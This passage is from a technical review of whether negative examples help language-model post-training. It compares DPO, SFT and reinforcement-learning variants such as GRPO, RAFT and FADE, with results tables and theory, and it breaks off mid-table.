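Better chosen responses also widen the gap between the two sides, so Pan and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate quality from the gap. With the gap held at about 3.5 reward points, raising the chosen responses' average score from −5.15 to −2.98 improved AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 33.0. They then kept the chosen responses identical and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 improved the result from 31.6 to 33.0, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 improved it from 28.4 to 29.2. (They also report larger gains from a wider gap, of 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses differed in those comparisons.)

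The study includes a positive-only control, trained with SFT on the best responses. The table compares the control's average score over the same five benchmarks with that of DPO on the same chosen responses.

| Training | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| SFT on the best responses | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| Online DPO, current model's responses rejected | 55.5 | 62.4 |
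| DPO, worst responses rejected | 56.6 | 64.3 |

SFT and online DPO perform similarly, as the theory predicts, and Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal comes overwhelmingly from the chosen responses. They don't compare SFT with the last row, where the rejected responses really are bad. There, DPO beats SFT on all five benchmarks with UltraFeedback and on four with Open Assistant 2. On UltraFeedback, SFT gains about 7 points to DPO's 10, so most, but not all, of the improvement needs no negatives. The comparison isn't exact, because SFT used twice the learning rate and had no reference model.

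Where the rejected responses come from may matter more than how bad they are. When Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of the UltraFeedback data with pairs that included the model's own responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, though truthfulness fell by about 2 points. According to their description of the datasets, the chosen responses stayed the same. If so, changing a tenth of the rejected responses had more effect than any change in their quality. However, the sampling procedure they describe would also have used the model's response as the chosen one whenever it scored higher than the original, which would improve the chosen responses too.

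### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues instead used data that should be too weak to teach the model anything. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which it had written the chosen response and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had written the rejected one, so no response was better than it could already produce. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

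| Model and data | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

In all three cases, SFT on the chosen responses makes the model worse, while DPO makes it slightly better, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Most of the difference between the two methods comes from the harm done by SFT. Reversing the labels in the last experiment gave 63.2, so DPO's gain there depended on which responses were labeled as chosen.

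A toy experiment on formatting gave a much larger effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4, but DPO with three-section answers chosen over two-section ones increased it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 sections when the two-section answers were chosen instead, and 6.1 when both the chosen and rejected answers had three. The model learned from the pairs to write more sections rather than exactly three, and nothing in the data set an upper limit.

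Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a full training recipe. The Tülu 3 preference data covered about 271,000 prompts, with responses written by models of up to 72 billion parameters and judged by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but generated responses only with small models and always labeled the larger model's response as chosen. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

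| Preference data | Chosen writer's own score | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of the datasets labelled by model size matched the original one. It also raised the score of another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's own preference data. Labelling by model size is crude, but the labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o gave a similar average score (62.9).

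Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with SFT on responses from Qwen models of different sizes. It improved only when the Qwen model was stronger than it was. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model helped more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. This is fairly strong evidence that the rejected responses contribute to the gains, although, as they note, the starting model had already had a lot of SFT on strong data and may have had little left to gain from more.

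### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this result for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. The correct rule is a direction $\theta^*$ in a space with many dimensions, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its own direction and $\theta^*$. A student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker one, $\theta_r$. If all the directions have length one, training on average moves the student along the difference between the teachers:

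$$\theta_0 \;\to\; \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta_r)$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the amount of training. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of each model's angle to $\theta^*$, and let $e$ be the part of each direction at right angles to $\theta^*$, which is the model's error. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle \;>\; 0$$

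The first term is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student. The second term does harm when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. Random errors are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions, so the second term is usually small. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student with 80% accuracy, at least 90% of teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

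The improvement guaranteed by the theorem can be small. In this example, if the errors of all three models are unrelated, the student's accuracy rises from 80% to at most about 80.2%. With too much training the student gets worse, because it ends up pointing along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, which is only 57% accurate. If the two teachers instead err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the difference, as shared features do in a preference pair. The difference is then about 85% accurate, so the student improves even if training never stops. Two models from the same family probably share many errors, which may be one reason the pairs in the Tülu experiments work so well.

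### Whether the two findings conflict

The formula that Pan and colleagues derived predicts delta learning. Suppose the model gives good responses 80% of the time, the writer of the chosen responses 60% and the writer of the rejected ones 50%. SFT on the chosen responses would bring the model down to 60%. Under the formula with $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the model's odds of a good response by $(0.6/0.5)/(0.4/0.5) = 1.5$, which raises it to 86%. A smaller $\beta$ would raise it further. The multiplier depends on the ratio between the two writers' odds of a good response, so weak chosen responses can still improve the model if the rejected ones are weaker.

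Pan and colleagues' experiments also contain a case that looks like delta learning. On UltraFeedback, training with the second-worst of five responses as chosen and the worst as rejected raised the average score from 54.5 to 59.8. We can't tell whether these chosen responses were worse than the model's own, because they give no reward score for the model's own responses and did not try SFT on the low-ranked ones.

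Much of the remaining disagreement could arise because the studies covered different ranges of response quality. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also stopped helping once they were roughly as good as those of the model being trained. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, changing the rejected responses would make little difference if most of the gaps were already wide enough, while improving the chosen responses would make a large difference if many of them were below the model's level. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two studies used different scoring scales. Scoring the starting model's own responses with the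 same reward model would be a simple test.

In both studies, training on some pairs made the model worse even though the chosen response was better than the rejected one. On Open Assistant 2, training Tülu to prefer low-ranked responses over the worst ones reduced its instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.5 and its average score by about a point. In the experiments of Geng and colleagues, training Tülu to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion one also made it worse than before. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during that training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is particularly harmful when even the rejected response is much better than what the model writes, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

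Delta learning also depends on generalisation between similar responses, which the simplest theory leaves out. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins more often in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict. Under this theorem, a response that never appears in the data gets no signal. Pan and colleagues use a similar theorem to argue that the data must include high-quality responses. Both theorems treat every response as separate, but when Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, a response with a similar meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. A model that becomes better than all of its training data must be relying on this kind of generalisation, because the better responses are not in the data.

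The best-known use of delta learning, in the DPO data for OLMo-3-7B, doesn't help decide whether chosen or rejected responses drive the gains. A model more than four times the size of the one being trained wrote the chosen responses, and a tiny model wrote the rejected ones. The pairs therefore probably combine good chosen responses with a very wide gap, so a benefit from them would fit either account. Blank and colleagues' SFT comparison on this data concerned sycophancy, not ability.

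### Separate weights for positive and negative feedback

DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses the same weight, which makes it hard to study either alone. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (2024), Abbas Abdolmaleki and colleagues proposed an objective that separates them:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y^+} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{y^-} \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\bigr)$$

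Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives a positive-only control with the same penalty, and setting it to 0 trains on negatives alone. The positive and negative examples need not be paired. The KL term reverses the usual penalty's arguments, so it averages over the reference model's responses and becomes very large if the trained model gives any of them near-zero probability.

This penalty makes it possible to learn from negatives alone. In the Australian example (Canberra 0.30, Sydney 0.60, Melbourne 0.10), six in seven of the reference model's wrong answers are Sydney and one in seven is Melbourne. With $\alpha = 0$, the best model is proportional to $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}} - \pi^-$, where $\pi^-$ is the distribution of wrong answers. At $\beta = 2$ this gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.34 and Melbourne 0.06. At $\beta \approx 1.43$ all the probability goes to Canberra. Below that value the objective has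 no maximum, and training lowers the probability of the wrong answers without limit, as the reversed SFT loss does.

Training on the right answers alone would also end with all the probability on Canberra. If someone labels every answer the reference model might give, the right answers and the wrong answers contain the same information, because each set determines the other. The results of training on each set can differ only when the labels are incomplete, the responses come from a source other than the reference model, or training stops early. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the objective on toy problems, simulated control tasks and language models, and found that it could be used with either kind of feedback or both, though training on negatives alone required a strong enough penalty.

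Tajwar and colleagues asked when a negative gradient helps, using toy problems, small synthetic language tasks and standard preference datasets. They compared methods such as DPO, which lower the probability of some responses, with methods that only raise probabilities, including SFT on the chosen responses of the same pairs. Methods with a negative gradient generally did better, as did methods that sample from the current model. The advantage was greatest when the reference model rarely gave the best responses.

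Their explanation is that SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole distribution of its data. If 60% of the chosen responses are excellent and 40% are mediocre, SFT moves the model toward the same mixture. An objective with a negative gradient can instead concentrate probability on the excellent responses, and it moves probability there faster. This would also fit the results of Pan and colleagues if SFT had already made most of their chosen responses fairly likely under Tülu, since there would be less probability left to move.

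### Comparisons with SFT in other settings

Chatbot users also give feedback without being asked, such as "that's wrong" or "thank you". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used a language model to find about 174,000 such remarks in a million conversations. They trained Mistral-7B with SFT on 8,448 responses that users had approved of. They then continued training with KTO, a preference method that works with unpaired examples, adding responses that users had called wrong. They also ran SFT on the same number of random chat responses. The table shows how often three judges preferred each trained model to the original.

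| Judge | SFT, random responses | SFT, approved responses | KTO with negatives added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 78% | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from training on chat responses at all. The negatives added 1 to 4 points, which may be an overestimate because the KTO model had an extra round of training and no model was trained for as long on positives alone. But the labels were noisy, so cleaner negatives might have helped more. In a check against 300 conversations annotated by a person, only 58 of the 134 remarks the method found were correct.

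Positive examples alone can also improve a model a lot when they closely match the task. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could satisfy ten slightly different versions of the same instruction. SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, made Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct slightly less reliable. SFT on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's responses to prompts similar to those in the test steadily improved it, and after 200 steps it satisfied all ten versions for more than 45% of the instructions.

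Preference data could favour DPO because people collect it with DPO in mind. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, addresses this by filtering the data to make it more suitable for SFT. On the filtered data, DPO lost some of its advantage in data efficiency but still did better than SFT.

Later work offers similar but weaker evidence. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes models trained to write logical arguments that a program can check. The 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO versions both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version solved 25 that the other did not, and the SFT version solved 8. DPO improved reliability more clearly, raising the 27-billion-parameter model's rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), several teams built their own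 training data and compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. On 100 prompts written by other teams, one team's SFT model won 11% of comparisons and its DPO model 9%, while another team's won 22% and 40%. Neither study has a positive-only control for the extra training that a later DPO stage adds along with the negatives.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports that the original model followed all the instructions in 52.7% of IFEval prompts, compared with 52.3% after SFT and 54.9% after DPO, averaged over four runs. Six other preference methods scored between 53.5% and 57.3%. The study also measured perplexity on 63 desirable responses, where lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. SFT reduced perplexity from 6.43 to 4.89, while DPO increased it to 7.10 and the other preference methods also increased it. Preference training therefore improved instruction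 following while making the desirable responses less probable, which is hard to explain if it works mainly by teaching models to imitate the chosen responses.

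## Wrong answers in reinforcement learning for reasoning

In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is right, so nobody has to judge which of two responses is better. Researchers can train the same model on its right answers alone, its wrong answers alone, or both, which makes a positive-only control easier to run than in preference tuning. In these experiments, how much the wrong answers help depends heavily on how many tries the trained model gets at each problem.

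### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets two right. With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, GRPO compares each reward with the group's average and gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens in the correct steps of a wrong answer.

If $p$ is the share of right answers in the group, the two advantages are

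$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Right answers | Each right answer | Each wrong answer | Total on each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In GRPO, the advantages in a group always sum to zero. GRPO strongly rewards a rare correct answer to a hard problem and strongly penalises a rare mistake on an easy one. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect.

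### Keeping only the right answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses no negative examples. The model answers each problem several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest before the next round. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared this method, which they call RAFT, with GRPO on about 860,000 mathematics problems. They also tested RAFT++, an improved version that corrects for sampling answers from a slightly older version of the model and stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% since the answer was sampled. They measured average single-try accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

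| Method | Wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | discarded | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | discarded | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | penalised equally | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | negative advantage | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO beats RAFT++, which trains only on positive examples, by just 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. RAFT++ learned faster for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed and fell behind. By then its entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, had dropped much further than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues infer that negative examples keep the model trying different approaches. But when they raised the limit on how much a token's probability could increase from 20% to 28%, entropy held up better and RAFT++ improved in the later rounds, so a small change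 to positive-only training can provide some of the same benefit.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a more closely controlled comparison, which set GRPO's negative advantages to zero and changed nothing else. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 19.1 to 39.8 without the negative advantages and to 41.1 with them. The model gave one answer per problem, and one more correct answer on a 30-question competition would account for half of the difference.

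### Training on wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with eight answers per problem, using either only the right answers or only the wrong ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right.

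This measure can rank models differently depending on $k$. On a test of two problems, a model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% at any $k$. A model that solves each problem 40% of the time scores 40% with one try but almost 100% with 256. The table gives percentages for 1 and 256 tries. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are school competitions. Weighted training gives right answers a reward of +0.1 and wrong ones −1.

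| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

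Training on wrong answers alone improves single-try accuracy nearly as much as GRPO does. Training on right answers alone leaves the model worse than the original when each gets 256 tries per problem. On MATH this already happens at four tries, where the trained model scores 81.6 and the original scores 83.7. The differences on AIME 2025 and AMC23 are less certain because these competitions have only 30 and 40 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points.

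With one try, weighted training scores 2.5 points higher on MATH than the run trained only on right answers, and with 256 tries it scores 5.5 points higher. On the two competitions, it scores up to one point lower with one try, but 5.0 and 13.4 points higher with 256. The negative examples therefore add little to single-try accuracy here, but they prevent a loss when the model has many tries.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first, with its reasoning switched off. Training on right answers alone did not improve it. Training on wrong answers alone raised its single-try score on MATH to 94.0, and GRPO raised it to 93.9, close to the 94.5 it already scored with reasoning switched on. The model evidently had the ability before training, and penalising errors was enough to bring it out.

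### Why penalties might preserve variety

Zhu and colleagues explain these results by how rewards and penalties move probability between answers. Rewarding an answer takes probability from all the others, including other right ones, while penalising an answer frees probability for the others. A model's own mistakes tend to be fairly likely answers, so penalising them should spread probability rather than concentrate it, just as lowering the most likely token spread it in the four-token example. Tokens the model is almost certain of, such as those of ordinary grammar, barely change, and training stops once the errors disappear.

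This can't be the full explanation. Right-only and wrong-only training differ only by a constant subtracted from every reward, which, as the Australian example showed, leaves the average on-policy step unchanged. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) classifies both methods as the same objective with a different baseline, the number subtracted from the reward. The difference in results must come from chance variation in the samples, from repeated updates on the same samples, or from the optimiser.

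Chance alone could make a model use fewer methods. Suppose a problem has two valid methods, and the model uses each half of the time without making mistakes. Right-only training still updates on every answer. If five of eight answers happen to use the first method, the model becomes more likely to use it, so it is likely to be the more common method in the next group too. Over many rounds the second method can disappear. Wrong-only training and GRPO make no update when every answer is right, so the model keeps using both methods.

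According to Decugis and colleagues, the optimiser could add a second effect. Each right answer indirectly lowers the logits of tokens the model never samples, and each wrong answer raises them, both by a small amount. In GRPO the two effects cancel because the advantages sum to zero. Without this balance a tiny push remains, which can still cause a substantial change because Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales each parameter's updates. Stronger penalties then raise the probability of everything the model never samples, including nonsense. This may be why the models that Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers got worse after hundreds of steps, while those given weighted training did not.

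Training only on wrong answers kept entropy close to its original level, training only on right answers reduced it quickly, and GRPO was in between. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' explanation and Wang and colleagues' endpoint probing, in which GRPO's penalties opposed the model's movement towards its final answers. But entropy is a poor measure of useful variety. In Decugis and colleagues' experiments, output was less diverse when entropy was higher.

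### Correct steps in wrong answers

A wrong answer often contains correct reasoning, which GRPO penalises along with the mistake. To see how this affects right answers, Deng and colleagues made a single GRPO update on one question, measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed, and reset the model for the next question. The log-probability rose very little for many questions and fell for some. When they removed the negative advantages, it usually rose much more, though on one of the three models it rose less for some questions.

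The most affected questions had wrong answers that were almost right, or that were right but in the wrong format. One question asked how many odd numbers there are among the primes below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the odd numbers, so it counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised the correct list of primes as much as the omission. Deng and colleagues call the result lazy likelihood displacement. It is worse when the right and wrong answers have similar hidden vectors, as with displacement in DPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that use search tools, and finds that mistakes to which the model gave a low probability have a particularly large effect.

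Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most lowered the probability of correct answers. This improved on GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five experiments. The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, came from solving five more problems on the AMC competition, as the other four benchmarks together showed no improvement.

Earlier work had tried to find the faulty step directly. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, used the following method:

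1. They trained a model with SFT on problems and solutions written by GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then sampled wrong solutions from it.
2. For each step of a wrong solution, they had the model continue from that point several times to estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer.
3. They cut the solution off after the first step at which this chance was lowest.
4. They ran DPO with a correct solution as the chosen response and the shortened wrong one as the rejected response.

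If $Q_i$ is the chance of success after step $i$, the advantage of that step is $A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$. Suppose the chance is 0.60 after the second step, 0.55 after the third and 0.05 after the fourth. The third step then has an advantage of −0.05 and the fourth −0.50, so the solution fails at the fourth step.

Setlur and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B. Additional training on the model's own right answers worked as well as doubling the number of SFT problems, and step-level DPO worked as well as using eight times as many. Ordinary DPO, which used whole wrong solutions, did not improve on SFT, so the benefit depended on locating the error. The eightfold figure overstates what the wrong answers contribute by themselves, because the continuations also supply information that a right-or-wrong label lacks.

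The same information can correct errors in the positive examples. A solution may reach the right answer despite an irrelevant or mistaken step, and SFT teaches the model to repeat that step. When Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into correct solutions, training on them made the model worse than the SFT model that had written them.

### Answers from an older model

Reinforcement learning on language models is often partly off-policy, because developers reuse each batch of answers for several updates or generate new ones while training continues. In Decugis and colleagues' programming runs, an answer could come from a model up to 30 steps old. The current model may no longer make the mistakes that an older model made.

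In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied how much such mistakes should count. They define the advantage as $A = r - V$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is an adjustable baseline. In the group with two right answers out of eight, a baseline equal to the average reward of 0.25 gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. Lowering it to 0.15 gives +0.85 and −0.15, and a baseline of zero leaves only positive examples. The choice of baseline affects the average update off-policy but not on-policy. For the off-policy case, they prove that training improves the model when the baseline is below the expected reward. They conclude that off-policy training should put more weight on right answers than on wrong ones.

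Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ splits the loss for a group of $K$ answers into two parts:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar r + \delta)\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;=\; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar r)\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;-\; \frac{\delta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The first part is the usual loss and the second is SFT on every answer, right or wrong. Both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interpret the second part as a regulariser that keeps the model close to the one that generated the answers. Weakening the negatives may therefore help because of this regularisation rather than because it puts more emphasis on right answers.

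Benchmark results are mixed. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), off-policy training with the lower baseline averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored 9.0 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 and 5.4 higher on GSM8K, but 4.5 lower on AMC23, 1.1 lower on AIME 2024 and 4.3 lower on AIME 2025. Weaker penalties helped on the easier benchmarks and possibly hurt on the competition benchmarks, though those have few problems.

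*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that a baseline can't solve the problem by itself, because stable training is only guaranteed if the baseline equals the lowest reward, which removes the negatives. The paper instead proposes giving right answers their full weight and reducing the weight of a wrong answer as the current model becomes less likely to give it.

### How strongly to weight wrong answers

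Decugis and colleagues compared many weightings in long training runs on competitive programming. They started from Qwen 2.5 7B after SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The positive-only run rewarded right answers with 1 and ignored wrong ones. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows pass@k on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 programming problems.

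| Training | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| Right answers only | 29.4 | 45.3 | 55.8 |
| Right answers only, favouring hard problems | 33.8 | 51.7 | 61.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, penalties doubled | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, favouring hard problems | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

Dr. GRPO beats the positive-only run by 8.0 points with one try and by 6.7 points with 100 tries. This gap is much larger than the one Xiong and colleagues found. Training length may be one reason, since these runs lasted about 20,000 steps and positive-only training tends to fall behind late in a run.

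Some of the gap probably has little to do with penalties. Ordinary right-only training makes many updates on problems the model already solves, whereas subtracting the group's average makes those updates small. The second right-only run avoided them by rewarding a right answer mainly when the others in its group were wrong. It closed more than half of the gap with one try per problem and most of it with 100, though it also trained for longer.

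FADE, the method that Decugis and colleagues propose, adjusts both the weight of each problem and the strength of the penalties during training:

$$A_i = (1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1} \times \begin{cases} r_i - \bar r & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (r_i - \bar r)/\delta & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the share of right answers in the group. The exponent is $\alpha = (1-\hat p)/\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the recent average success rate over all problems. The factor $\delta$ is normally 1, but it falls to as little as 0.3 when entropy drops below a target, which makes penalties up to 3.3 times as strong.

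If the model's average success rate is one quarter, $\alpha$ is 3. The advantages in a group with two right answers out of eight are then multiplied by $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$, and those in a group with six right answers by $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$. When the average success rate reaches one half, $\alpha$ is 1 and the extra emphasis on hard problems disappears.

FADE scores 11 to 13 points higher than the positive-only run. Most of that gain comes from using balanced negatives and favouring hard problems, since Dr. GRPO with a fixed preference for hard problems scores within 0.4 points of FADE with one attempt and within 2.2 points with 100. On the previous version of the benchmark, FADE has no advantage over that fixed weighting. Doubling the penalties throughout training made results worse on v6, so there is little evidence so far that scheduling stronger penalties helps by itself.

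### Base models and hard problems

Penalising wrong answers can only help if the model's alternatives are better. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Xiong and colleagues found that groups of answers with no right ones can do considerable harm. When every wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and there is no baseline, training on such a group makes all its answers less likely. Leaving these groups out improved training more than leaving out groups with only right answers. Zhu and colleagues also penalised such groups when they trained only on wrong answers, yet their models performed well. However, they tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. A likely explanation is that when a weaker model fails repeatedly, its alternatives are also wrong, so penalties just move it from one error to another. Training Llama only on wrong answers would test this.

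Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's improvement over plain +1 and −1 rewards to the fact that it ignores groups in which every answer is wrong. One of their experiments conflicts with this. Subtracting each group's average reward also sets the advantages in an all-wrong group to zero, but this step alone did not improve the reward.

The best penalty strength may also depend on model size. Decugis and colleagues made penalties two to three times as strong in some of their 7-billion-parameter runs, but only 1.25 times as strong for a 32-billion-parameter model. They argue that a smaller model's right answers rely on a few brittle patterns, so rewarding those answers narrows the model faster. On the larger model, FADE improved on Dr. GRPO by only 1.1 points with one try and 1.6 points with 100. They did not do a positive-only run at that size.

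Even balanced penalties don't always preserve performance over many tries. Decugis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to fix real software bugs, and described its performance by how quickly the share of unsolved problems shrinks with more tries:

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \;\propto\; k^{-b}$$

Before reinforcement learning, $b$ was 0.39, so ten times as many tries reduced the share of unsolved problems to 41% of its previous value. Dr. GRPO made the model more accurate but lowered $b$ to 0.34, so the same increase in tries reduced the share only to 46%. The model mostly learned to almost always solve problems it had sometimes solved before, and made little progress on the hardest ones. Giving hard problems more weight, with the same balance of rewards and penalties, kept $b$ at 0.39.

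## Which negatives teach most: near-misses, random negatives and mislabelled ones

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own wrong answers, but developers who build a dataset or train a search system have to choose their negative examples, which can be anything from random text to near-misses. Models usually learn more from near-misses, but a response that looks almost right is also more likely to be a good one that was mislabelled.

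### Scoring answers with two adapters

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, wanted to vary the numbers of positive and negative examples separately, which DPO doesn't allow because its examples come in pairs. They trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the same base model. Both adapters learned by ordinary SFT, one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong ones. The combined model, Likra, scores each option $a$ for a multiple-choice question $q$ by the difference:

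$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi^{+}(a \mid q) - w \log \pi^{-}(a \mid q)$$

The weight $w$ is normally 1, and accuracy peaked when it was between 0.9 and 1. The negative adapter is trained to imitate wrong answers, and only the later subtraction lowers their probability.

Suppose the question is "What can a flower become?" and the positive adapter gives "a leaf" a log-probability of −4 and "a fruit" −5. The positive adapter alone would choose "a leaf". If the negative adapter gives them −3 and −5, subtracting these leaves scores of −1 and 0, so Likra chooses "a fruit".

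Most of the experiments used Mistral-7B and ARC, a set of school science questions with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. The negative adapter learned from one randomly chosen wrong option per question. The table also includes HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test and model | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
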